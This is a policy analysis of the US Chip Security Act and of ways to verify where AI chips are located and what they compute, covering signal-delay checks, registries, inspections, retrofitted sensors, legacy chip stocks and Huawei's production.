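Huizenga introduced the House bill on 15 May 2025 with seven co-sponsors, and the group was evenly split between the parties (U.S. House of Representatives, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Senate version the same month. The first text gave the Commerce Department 180 days to act, and the July 2025 draft extended this to a year. Huizenga also drafted an amendment to the previous year's defence bill (2025), but the Act did not become law that year.

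The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us's *Chip Security Act*, which copies the congressional record. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) gives the same date.

Supporters then tried again to attach the bill to the annual defence authorisation, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, *Tech* (2026), a news report on the website of Senator Jim Banks' office, said that the Act would go into a package of changes to the Senate's defence bill. This did not guarantee that it would pass, because Democrats had just voted against opening debate on the defence bill for unrelated reasons. In October, the full House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate's had only come through committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper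 and Burke, 2026).

Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support for the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reported the next day that Scott's was the last approval needed and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the Act in the defense bill. The Act was close to passing, but Congress had not yet released the final text, so its terms may differ from those of the June amendment.

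### The dispute over feasibility

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, called the tracking requirements that lawmakers wanted "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, gave a different account to MIT Technology Review in November, which Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports. Foster recalled that NVIDIA's representatives had said "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's questions. Foster has an interest in the bill, so his memory of a conversation is weak evidence by itself. But the CAIS Action Fund also quotes NVIDIA as having called software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop", and developers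 have already demonstrated one on H100s.

The two accounts are compatible if the association's doubt is about scale. A chip may be able to sign a timed reply even though nobody has run such checks on millions of chips in dozens of countries. In its analysis of the 2025 bill, CSIS noted that the network of trusted servers did not yet exist and warned that major changes to a chip's design take two or three years. That warning matters much less now that the June text does not call for hardware changes.

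The basic equipment would be cheap. Estimates that CSIS cites put the firmware update at under $1 million and a network of 100 to 500 landmarks at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The top landmark figure is about 62 cents a year for each of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count. Companies would also have to pay for audits, legal work and staff to follow up problems. The Congressional Budget Office expects BIS to need the equivalent of ten more employees, at about $12 million from 2026 to 2031.

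CSET's assessment deserves more weight than the lobbying on either side. It compared methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and found signal-delay checks and physical inspections the most feasible. It rated signal delay as more robust than other ways of locating chips, inventory software, video inspections, or asking owners to mail in chips for examination. It also expects signal delay to cost less than inspections as the number of chips grows, because repeating a check from a server is far easier than sending an inspector back.

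CSET concludes that location checks would have a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and would help BIS by generating leads and making smuggling more expensive. It warns, however, that the checks have significant shortcomings that reduce their net value and have received too little attention.

It therefore advises regulators to let each responsible company choose its own method at first. After a period of testing, BIS could make one method compulsory or keep the choice open. The drawback is that early results from different companies would be hard to compare. CSET would allow less flexibility in reporting. It wants a single body to know where each chip should be, even after several sales, and a third party certified by BIS to run the servers, so that nobody with a conflict of interest controls them.

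### NVIDIA's fleet software

NVIDIA began offering its own location check before any law required one. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a free, optional tool for monitoring customers' chips across data centres. The company confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the tool uses server data and signal delays, and covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, about 0.5% of Epoch AI's figure of 20.2 million.

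On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA made the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" outside the United States, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Neoclouds are young companies that buy GPUs and rent them out. NVIDIA gave no start date, and the tool remains optional for other customers. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) added that a new head of compliance would report to Huang and the board.

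NVIDIA can impose this condition because neoclouds want its next chips. It already asks them for customer lists before allocating GPUs. Losing future allocations would not deter a smuggler's shell company that plans to vanish after receiving its one shipment. The condition will probably work best on established companies that might otherwise be careless about whom they sell or rent to.

The arrangement also creates the conflict of interest that CSET wants to avoid, since NVIDIA earns money from the sales its own software would monitor. The CAIS Action Fund presents company control as an advantage, because the government would receive location data only when there was credible evidence of diversion. But it also quotes a White House adviser who said that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because it is profitable. If he was right, a company should not decide which evidence is credible.

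### Which chips each option reaches

The June text applies when someone exports, re-exports or transfers a chip. A chip that left the United States earlier and has stayed with the same foreign owner would not need a mechanism, although BIS would gain the power to verify the location of any chip already exported. A lawful resale abroad would bring an old chip under the rule, but smugglers do not report their resales.

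What a check could reach in practice depends on the method.

| Method | Chips already exported | Chips since resold | Chips whose owner stops answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Any chip at a known address, if the owner admits inspectors | Only if inspectors learn the new address | Inspectors can visit the last known address |
| Company statement | Chips the company still controls | None, though the company must account for their disposal | No evidence about any chip |
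| Signal-delay check | Chips with a signing key, once the owner installs the software | Chips whose new owner keeps the software running | Last confirmed location only |

Signal checks do not work on chips too old to sign a reply, but inspections and company statements can cover them. Inspections do not depend on the owner's word, but they require people on site. Inspectors can save time by checking a random sample. If an owner of 10,000 chips has secretly sold 500, checking 59 randomly chosen serial numbers will find at least one missing chip with a probability of 1 − 0.95^59, or about 95%. Inspectors have to draw the sample from BIS's records of the owner's purchases, because an owner who chose the sample would leave out the chips it had sold.

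Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, which could mean visits on a predictable schedule, whereas nuclear inspectors rely on short notice. Rehman has no legal background, and the bill's wording does not prevent surprise visits. But the point is sound, because an owner who knows the date can prepare. The Commerce Department could address the problem in its regulations.

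Company statements suit a large American cloud provider that runs its own data centres abroad. They cost little and cover chips that are switched off. But they depend entirely on the company's honesty and record-keeping, and they stop being useful when chips pass to an unknown buyer, which is usually where smuggling starts.

Signal checks can in principle follow a chip through any number of sales, because the chip keeps its key. This only works if each new owner keeps the software running and someone keeps track of where the chip should be. The July 2025 draft required the export licence holder to report diversion. After two resales, that company might know nothing about the chip, so CSET wants one body to stay responsible for it through every resale.

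### When a chip stops answering

A verifier can notice a missing reply only if it knows that the chip exists. The June amendment would let BIS keep a record of exported chips, with the location and current user of each, so BIS would not have to rely on owners to declare their chips.

A chip's failure to respond to a location check is still weak evidence that it has been diverted. CSIS notes that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, and many data centres have limited internet access or deliberately have none. Sites without a connection could use inspections or company statements instead, but BIS would need to agree to this in advance, or every such site would appear to have diverted its chips.

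A deadline for explanations makes a chip's silence stronger evidence that it was diverted. Suppose a country has imported 10,000 chips, smugglers have diverted 200 of them, and none of the 200 replies. If 5% of the other 9,800 are also silent in a given week because they are switched off or faulty, BIS sees 690 silent chips, of which 29% are diverted. If owners then have 30 days to reconnect their chips or explain, and only 0.5% of the 9,800 are still silent at the end, 249 silent chips remain and 80% of them are diverted, a high enough share to justify sending inspectors.

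The June amendment similarly allows the department's rule to require a report to BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after a reasonable time for the owner to verify or repair it. This is stricter than the July 2025 draft, under which a licence holder had to report only if it obtained credible information that something was wrong, so a company that asked no questions would have had nothing to report. The stricter duty will apply only if the department includes it in the rule.

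At first, BIS should treat a chip that does not report its location as a lead to investigate. If the owner misses the deadline and then refuses an inspection, or inspectors do not find the chip, BIS should treat it as diverted when deciding on the owner's next licence. Refusing licences is its main sanction, since the bill does not provide for disabling chips. The deadline has to be short, because a shell company may disappear within weeks. BIS would also need staff for inspections. The Congressional Budget Office's estimate of ten extra employees covers writing regulations, processing licences, finding unlicensed exporters and preparing reports, but does not mention inspections abroad.

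BIS can wait before it accuses anyone, but a verifier of AI training rules that wants to rule out a forbidden run has to assume that silent chips may be working. If the 249 chips in the example were H100s in one cluster, they could reach the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft limit of 10^24 operations in about 47 days. All 690 could do it in 17 days, before the 30-day deadline for explanations.

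## AI chips already installed

Location checks can work on many chips already abroad, because an H100 has a signing key and needs only new software. Training is harder to verify on installed chips. No chipmaker yet sells a chip that logs its training work as Shavit proposed, so a verification regime that began tomorrow would have to treat nearly every AI chip as legacy hardware.

### The size of the stock

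Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the computing power that makers had sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. This unit compares chips by their rated number of 8-bit calculations per second. Google's TPUv7 is rated at about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The number of physical chips also happens to be about 20 million, because fast new chips and slower, cheaper ones roughly balance out.

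Of these chips, about 16 million H100-equivalents were in use at the end of 2025 if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. The other 4 to 8 million were in transit or waiting for a data centre, so inspectors who visited only working sites would miss them.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* warns that most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The figures for NVIDIA are the most reliable and those for Amazon the least. The database covers five large designers and does not subtract retired chips. It is good enough to show the scale of the problem, but a verifier could not use it to catch a prover that under-declared by 10%.

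The total computing power of installed AI chips tripled in 2025, and growth has since slowed a little. According to Epoch AI, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, the installed total will eventually grow at the same rate. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* puts the past year's growth in computing capacity at 2.6 times. At that pace, the total would rise from 20 million H100-equivalents in late 2025 to about 52 million by the end of 2026. Google's chips alone added 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

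Growth may slow further. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI sees no guarantee that it will keep rising quickly after 2026.

### How long chips stay in use

Developers of the most capable models replace their chips fairly quickly. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. Owners then use the chips for other work.

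Estimates differ on how long that lasts. In 2025 Alphabet spread the cost of its servers over six years in its accounts and Meta over five and a half, while Amazon cut the period for some of its servers from six years to five because AI technology was changing so fast. The investor Michael Burry argued that the true figure was two or three years and that the companies were overstating their profits. Rental market evidence from 2026 supports the longer estimates. Hourly GPU rental prices rose by about 30%, and Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre that xAI had opened in 2024.

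This dispute is about when a chip stops paying for itself, which matters less to a prover that wants to avoid checks. According to Epoch AI, NVIDIA's A100, the generation before the H100, does a little under a third of an H100's work and draws 400 watts against 700. A training run at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft limit of 10^24 operations would use about 353,000 kilowatt-hours on A100s and 195,000 on H100s. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, the difference is about $16,000, or twice that with cooling and other overheads, which is too little to make any government abandon a secret training run.

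### The share without the mechanism

Suppose that from some date, year 0, every new chip carries a verification mechanism. Call the stock on that date S. If the stock grows by a factor g each year and nobody retires anything, it reaches S × g^t after t years, and S of it still has no mechanism. The share without it is therefore

S / (S × g^t) = g^(−t).

| Years after year 0 | g = 1.5 | g = 2 | g = 2.6 (latest rate) | g = 3 (2025) |
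|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 50% | 38% | 33% |
| 2 | 44% | 25% | 15% | 11% |
| 3 | 30% | 12.5% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| 4 | 20% | 6% | 2.2% | 1.2% |

At the latest rate, chips without the mechanism would make up about 2% of the stock after four years. Retirements would reduce that share further, but it would not fall to zero if any maker left the mechanism out.

But S itself does not shrink. If year 0 were the end of 2026, S would be about 52 million H100-equivalents, and 1% of it would be 520,000. Four years later, that 1% would be only 0.02% of the world's computing power, yet at its rated speed it could still perform 10^24 operations in about half an hour. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), one million H100-equivalents could run dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at the same time.

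Better algorithms make old chips more useful. Epoch AI expects efficiency gains to let small, cheap models quickly match today's best. If the number of operations needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a model that takes 10^25 operations today would take about 6 × 10^23 in four years. An owner of old chips could then train 16 times as many such models, and each run would fall below the draft limit.

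If two states mainly fear losing a race to each other, the share is the better measure, because better algorithms also help whoever has the new chips. Petrie and colleagues' model of when states would keep an agreement fits this case, since it depends on a cheat's chance of winning. Absolute capacity matters more if a rule is meant to prevent anyone from building a model above a fixed level of danger. The old chips are then as much of a problem in year 4 as in year 0, and probably a bigger one.

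### The years before year 0

CNAS's estimate of 18 months to four years covers only the development work. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) adds the time needed for new chips to replace the old ones. It allows one to four years for manufacturers to change all the leading designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before the previous generation is no longer useful for frontier development. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years after manufacturers start, so a project that began in January 2027 would finish between late 2030 and late 2034.

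Slower growth would lengthen this estimate, because the new chips would take longer to outnumber the old ones. Petrie and Aarne also call their engineering figure rough, since NVIDIA does not publish its design schedules.

Chipmakers would keep selling chips without the mechanism while developing it. If development took 18 months at the latest growth rate, 52 million H100-equivalents would grow to about 220 million by year 0. If it took four years and growth slowed to doubling each year, the total would be about 830 million. Delay doesn't change the percentages in the table, but it multiplies the capacity they refer to.

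This is an argument for installing a simple mechanism early instead of waiting for a good one. CNAS points out that governments need not use the necessary security features as soon as chips have them. Governments could therefore require the features before agreeing on any rules to enforce. But a root of trust with a flaw in its read-only memory would spread through the stock of installed chips just as quickly.

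### Registration and inspection first

Two of the main surveys of AI verification suggest starting with people and paperwork. Scher and Thiergart think governments could begin physical inspections immediately. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that declared chips stay there. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews the readiest of their six types of verification, because they have precedents and need no new technology. These methods work as well for older chips, such as the A100, as for the newest ones.

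Ownership is also unusually concentrated now. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A registry could cover most of that power by listing the serial number, owner and site of each chip at these five American companies. This will probably become harder as chips age, because large companies may sell their old chips to many smaller buyers. If the registry existed before those sales, it could record them as they happened instead of reconstructing them later.

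Smuggled chips are the most obvious gap. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) had entered China illegally by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing power. A full declaration would have to include these chips, which US law had forbidden China to buy. China might refuse to make one unless the agreement barred anyone from using the list against its suppliers.

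Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that states may find it politically difficult to grant this much access. A count also shows only where the chips are, but cameras and tamper-evident seals can show that nobody has moved or opened a server since the last visit. Petrie and Aarne, like Ansari, consider tamper evidence sufficient for verification. Cameras and simple seals are available now, but Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof enclosures for whole servers among the devices engineers still have to design.

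Repairs break seals, which makes tampering harder to detect. If a site has 20,000 sealed servers and technicians have to open 1% of them each month, inspectors will find 200 broken seals on every monthly visit, nearly all from legitimate repairs. The site would need to record each repair, perhaps on camera, so that inspectors could distinguish repairs from tampering.

An employee may know what the chips are computing, which seals and cameras don't show. Suppose a forbidden run needs 100 people who understand what they are doing, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With 20 people it is 18%. A government would choose its most loyal staff and might threaten them, so the real chance could be much lower. Baker and colleagues therefore call the effectiveness of whistleblowing unclear. The usefulness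 of interviews depends on how well accomplices can lie. Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the prover's consent, but other countries may find it hard to check the agencies' reports.

The case for starting with a registry is still strong, because Baker and colleagues expect provers to be able to get around the technical methods until researchers have made substantial progress. A registry would also tell governments where to install sensors and taps later.

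### Power sensors

Engineers could attach monitoring devices to chips already in use. The simplest would measure electricity use. Baker and colleagues describe a version in which the verifier repeats parts of the declared jobs to check them, as in Shavit's scheme, and uses the sensors to estimate the chips' total computing. Any computing beyond the declared jobs is unexplained.

For example, 1,000 H100s at full power use 504,000 kilowatt-hours in 30 days, excluding cooling. If confirmed jobs account for 450,000 of those, the remaining 54,000 could have powered about 77,000 chip-hours of secret work, or 28% of the chip-hours that a run at the draft limit requires.

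Sensor errors matter more at larger sites. Sensors accurate to within 5% could miss 36,000 chip-hours a month at this site, which is too little for a forbidden run. At a site with 10,000 chips, they could miss 360,000, which is more than enough for one.

A prover could also exaggerate how much computing its honest jobs need. Baker and colleagues therefore want a way to calculate how efficiently a job should run on a particular cluster. They also want tests that detect code and data designed to pass when the verifier repeats only part of a job. Nobody has solved either problem. The verifier would also need suitable sensors and a cluster that both sides trust.

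Scher and Thiergart considered whether power readings alone could distinguish training from other work. They think this would probably be difficult if a state tried to disguise its training. It might be feasible if the prover gave the verifier temporary access to its code, because the verifier could then record the power readings of known jobs.

### Network taps and slower connections

A network tap provides more detailed evidence. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange data, and a tap would copy this traffic so that a trusted computer could compare it with the job the prover declared. The tap would miss work done entirely within one server, but a server with eight H100s would need about four years to reach the draft limit.

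Taps need no key inside the AI chip, so owners could fit them to old clusters and to chips from any maker. Baker and colleagues see a larger obstacle in analyzing the traffic, because researchers still have to find a way to establish from it that a cluster ran the declared job and nothing else. Taps would also handle a company's models and data, so both sides would have to inspect their design before trusting them. The strongest versions would need new hardware next to the chip, which reduces the advantage of a retrofit.

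The verifier could limit the traffic, much as RAND's fixed set would, instead of watching it. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, for example, 128 chips with only a slow connection to the outside. This connection could carry the text that a finished model reads and writes, but not the much larger flow of data from training across groups. Engineers could probably build this with minor changes to existing equipment. The verifier would need access to the building but not to any code.

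A group of 128 H100s would still reach 10^24 operations in about 90 days, so inspectors would have to visit more often than that or make the groups smaller. Several groups might also train together over the slow connections, and the fixed set has the same weakness.

### Retrofitted guarantee processors

Petrie and colleagues proposed a guarantee processor, a small trusted computer beside each AI chip. Petrie and Aarne discuss several ways to add one to existing servers. It could go into a spare expansion slot and read the AI chip's memory, or replace an existing part, such as the network card. They consider replacing the network card promising because another company might be able to make the new card without the chipmaker's help.

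Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, and then retrofit it to existing chips. Petrie and Aarne wanted the technology to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. As a rough guide, they suggest developers would accept an extra 1–2% on the cost of a data centre in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations required it, and up to 20% if senior political leaders backed it.

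The weak point of a retrofitted processor is its connection to the chip. An owner can separate the two more easily than if the processor were built into the same silicon, or might feed the processor false readings. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting both in a secure enclosure. The processors would also need their own secure supply chain, because they would be installed after the chips had left the factory. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, NVIDIA's confidential computing would have prevented an outside device from reading the chip's memory, so NVIDIA might have had to change it.

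A firmware update would avoid the need for new hardware, but only the chip's maker can sign one, and it would be no more secure than the chip already is. Software on the server's main processor is even easier. In 2025, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were working on software that uses trusted execution environments to keep a credible record of how a developer trained a model. This could help a company persuade its customers, but like the rest of confidential computing, it is vulnerable to an owner with physical access.

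### Exempting small holdings

A verification regime could save effort by ignoring owners with only a few chips. Baker and colleagues confine their study to work that uses thousands of chips for several months, so that verification does not intrude on smaller users.

The lower a rule's compute limit, the fewer chips it can let each owner exempt. An H100 would need 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, to perform the 10^24 operations of the draft limit. An exempt owner could therefore have about 32 H100s, or four servers, without being able to reach that limit within a year. If the limit were 10^26 operations, the same reasoning would allow about 3,200 chips, close to the scale that Baker and colleagues have in mind.

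Owners might also pool their chips. A hundred exempt owners with 32 H100s each could reach 10^24 operations in less than four days if they could train together efficiently. Scher and Thiergart expect that a state violating an agreement would spread its training out in this way, and conclude that a regime may have to monitor even fairly small data centres. Exemptions would be safer if owners still had to register their chips, because a registry could show that many small holdings belonged to the same company or had recently changed hands.

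### Retiring the oldest chips

Governments could also pay owners to scrap chips that cannot be made verifiable. The best candidates from NVIDIA are chips older than the H100, because they lack an on-chip root of trust. Epoch AI's sales figures include about a million A100s and A800s (the version for China) sold in 2022 and 2023. Their combined computing power equals that of about 320,000 H100s, less than 2% of the stock at the end of 2025.

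Replacing that computing power with H100s at $25,000 each would cost about $8 billion, compared with $500 billion for the whole stock at the end of 2025. New chips would also use less electricity for the same work, so some owners might accept a partial payment. Ending free updates, which Microsoft has done to push owners off Windows 10, might not work for chips, because an A100 in a closed data centre can keep training models without updates.

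The programme would miss A100s sold before 2022 and any whose owners did not report them. If 5% of the million chips stayed hidden, together they could reach the draft limit in about 17 hours. Inspectors would therefore have to check the serial numbers of the scrapped chips against sales records.

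## AI chip makers outside a verification regime

Legacy chips matter less each year as owners install new ones, provided that the new ones have the verification mechanism. This condition fails when a vendor outside the regime keeps selling chips without the mechanism.

Suppose holdouts supply a fraction h of the computing power sold each year after year 0. After t years, the chips without the mechanism are the original stock S plus h × S × (g^t − 1), so their share of the total is

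g^(−t) + h(1 − g^(−t)).

With h at 3% and the latest growth rate of 2.6, the share after four years is 2.2% from legacy chips plus 2.9% from the holdouts' chips, or about 5%. Waiting longer will never bring the share below 3%.

### Who designs the chips

NVIDIA's chips supply more than 60% of the world's AI computing power, and Google's and Amazon's supply much of the rest, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Epoch AI also tracks AMD and Huawei, and estimates that the five companies' chips together supply the large majority of the total. Its count leaves out Chinese firms such as Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba, which are all increasing production.

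Developers of the most capable models use chips from several makers. Google trains its Gemini models on its own Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), while Anthropic uses chips from NVIDIA, Google and Amazon. A regime that accepted only NVIDIA's reports would therefore miss much of the computing power at these developers, including most of Google's. Epoch AI found that Google was the largest owner of AI computing power at the end of 2025.

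| Designer | Security features it has made public | Who mostly runs the chips |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Root of trust, signed reports and confidential computing on the AI chip, since the H100 | Many buyers |
| Google | Its own security chips in servers; protected areas on TPUs for a private AI service | Google, which also rents them out |
| Amazon | Nitro, a hardware system meant to keep its own staff out of customers' machines | Amazon, which also rents them out |
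| AMD | Protected virtual machines on server processors, which can work alongside its AI chips | Many buyers |
| Huawei | Confidential computing, built or announced | Chinese companies and Huawei itself |

CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) concludes that chips from AMD, Intel and NVIDIA already have many of the features a verification scheme would need. But the companies designed these features to reassure customers rather than regulators.

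Unlike NVIDIA, Google and Amazon mostly run their chips in their own data centres, so the company that certifies the chips is also the company a regulator would be checking. If Google held the root key for its TPUs, it could in principle certify a false report about its own training. A regulator would need evidence that Google does not control, which it could get, for example, by watching factory staff certify each chip's key. Huawei is in the same position wherever it runs its own chips.

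### Huawei's output

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025, when NVIDIA sold 4.5 million AI chips, and will produce 1.5 million in 2026, against NVIDIA's 5.9 million. The gap in computing power is larger, because Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the performance of an H100. Huawei's 2026 output comes to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of NVIDIA's 23 million.

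About half of Huawei's 2026 chips are a version designed for the stage when a trained model reads its input. This version uses slower memory, so it is less suitable for training.

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is probably one of China's largest AI data centres. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that it runs about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these have the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, or 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the campus will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

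In a race between states, 7% is small, but 81,000 H100s running at their rated speed would reach the draft limit of 10^24 operations in about three and a half hours. A run of 10^26 operations would take them about two weeks. Huawei's chips usually fall further short of their rated speed than NVIDIA's do because Huawei's software is less mature, but even at a quarter of the rated speed, 10^24 operations would take less than a day.

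Horinger also shows what a verifier can learn without the maker's help. Cottier and Bye bought satellite images, identified the cooling units on the roofs, and worked out how much electricity the buildings could use. They excluded one zone because it had too little cooling for AI chips, and took moving fans and water vapour as signs that a building was operating. They then used sales estimates to infer which chips were inside, which gave a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. So outsiders can find a site this large and estimate its capacity to within a factor of about two, but they can't tell what the chips are computing.

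### Chinese developers and Huawei's chips

Chinese developers had trouble training on Ascend chips at first. According to Epoch AI, the AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to NVIDIA. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* also reported that Huawei's chips had delayed DeepSeek's next model.

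By 2026 several developers were committing to Chinese hardware on a large scale. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) describes a report that the AI company Z.ai has built a one-gigawatt data centre with only Chinese chips and switched part of it on. DeepSeek plans a cluster of similar size using the Ascend 950DT, the version of the new chip with faster memory (Gerke, *Huawei Ascend 950DT*). The delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is plausible.

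Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in September 2026 that Ascend chips now outsell NVIDIA's in China. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that Huawei found NVIDIA's share of the Chinese market hard to establish. Smuggled chips are one reason. Epoch AI estimates that the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 match about nine months of Huawei's 2026 output. Buyers took legal risks to get the smuggled chips, which suggests that many developers choose Huawei because they can't get enough NVIDIA chips.

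### The H20 dispute

The H20 was a slower chip that NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market to stay within US export limits. In April 2025 the US government started requiring a licence to sell it there, which halted sales. In July the government said it would grant the licences. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, described resuming sales as a condition for restarting Chinese shipments of materials that American industry needed.

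On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoors (hidden ways for an outsider to monitor or control a chip) in its H20. The regulator published no technical evidence. It cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, which the Chip Security Act had proposed two months earlier. It also said American experts had revealed that NVIDIA's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

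NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors. A few days later David Reber, its chief security officer, wrote that they also had no kill switches or spyware, and that adding such features would help hackers. Reber and CNAS both cite the Clipper chip as an example to avoid. The US government promoted this encryption device in the 1990s, and it let officials read the messages it protected.

Attestation could not settle the dispute. An H20's signed report might show which firmware was running, but NVIDIA, the company under suspicion, wrote that firmware and certified the key that signed the report.

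In August 2025, according to press reports, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, especially for government work, and NVIDIA told some suppliers to stop working on it. In November, Reuters reported that Beijing had told data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. In December, President Trump said he would allow sales of the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers. Chinese customs officers at first kept the H200 out, but in January 2026 Beijing approved some purchases, according to Reuters.

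Four months after Reber's denial, NVIDIA announced its location tool, Fleet Intelligence. The tool is consistent with his denial, because customers install it openly and it cannot switch a chip off. But it showed that the location checks the regulator had worried about were practical.

### How long the leverage lasts

The H20 dispute fits a prediction that Ansari reports from a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues. In the model, export controls that are too strict speed up the rival's own innovation, and controls that are too loose allow constant evasion. The dispute is weak evidence for the prediction because Beijing had been trying to replace foreign chips for years, and fear of tracking features gave officials a reason to do what they already wanted to do. The H20 was also already outdated, and NVIDIA had not added any tracking feature.

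There is stronger evidence that China still depends on foreign manufacturing. When analysts took apart Huawei's Ascend 910C, they found processor dies from the Taiwanese company TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips and sends data to the processor quickly. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before the US tightened export controls in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of NVIDIA's until 2028.

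*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, argues that even if Huawei increased its output a hundredfold by 2027, it would produce less than half as much as NVIDIA. This fits Epoch AI's figures only if one counts just the Huawei chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory. NVIDIA's 2026 output is nearly 200 times that of those chips, but 25 times that of all Huawei's chips.

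In 2023 TSMC dominated chip production below 7 nanometres, and its only competitors were Samsung and Intel. It still makes the leading AI chips of NVIDIA, Google, Amazon and AMD, so a rule enforced at its factories would reach four of the five largest designers. Ansari nevertheless thinks this period of leverage is closing, and warns that China is investing to end its dependence on foreign chipmakers. Some of the experts he cites describe Chinese chips as close to recent Western designs, while others describe them as generations behind.

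If the leverage depends on relative output, Epoch AI's projections suggest that it will last somewhat beyond 2032, Ansari's pessimistic date. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 12–18% of what Epoch AI expects NVIDIA to make in 2028. Huawei's long-term plan to compensate for less advanced factories is to stack layers of logic, and its first Ascend chip to do so is not due until 2030.

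This leverage lets foreign suppliers limit how many Ascends Huawei can make, but it gives them no say in what security hardware the chips include. Huawei already makes enough chips each year to exceed a rule's fixed limit many times over. The leverage works better on buyers in other countries. Huawei had been exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), but has since put its global rollout on hold because it cannot meet demand at home (Shilov, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, 2026). A Malaysian company that dislikes a tracking feature in American chips therefore has few alternatives for now. That could change as Huawei releases new chips, the first of which is due in early 2027 (AsiaOne, *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*,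 2026).

### Export permission in return for features

CNAS proposes that the US Commerce Department define a set of security features and exempt chips that have them from any new export restrictions. In October 2023, the department had invited ideas for hardware that could limit the training of large models and might then qualify for an exemption. CNAS also expects the exemption to discourage foreign companies from removing American parts from their products to escape US rules.

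Under this bargain, access to the Chinese market gives NVIDIA and AMD a reason to spend money on security that few of their customers request. Makers of Blu-ray players similarly accept security rules because they need the keys to the films. CFR's figures suggest that access would be valuable to Chinese buyers too, since three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

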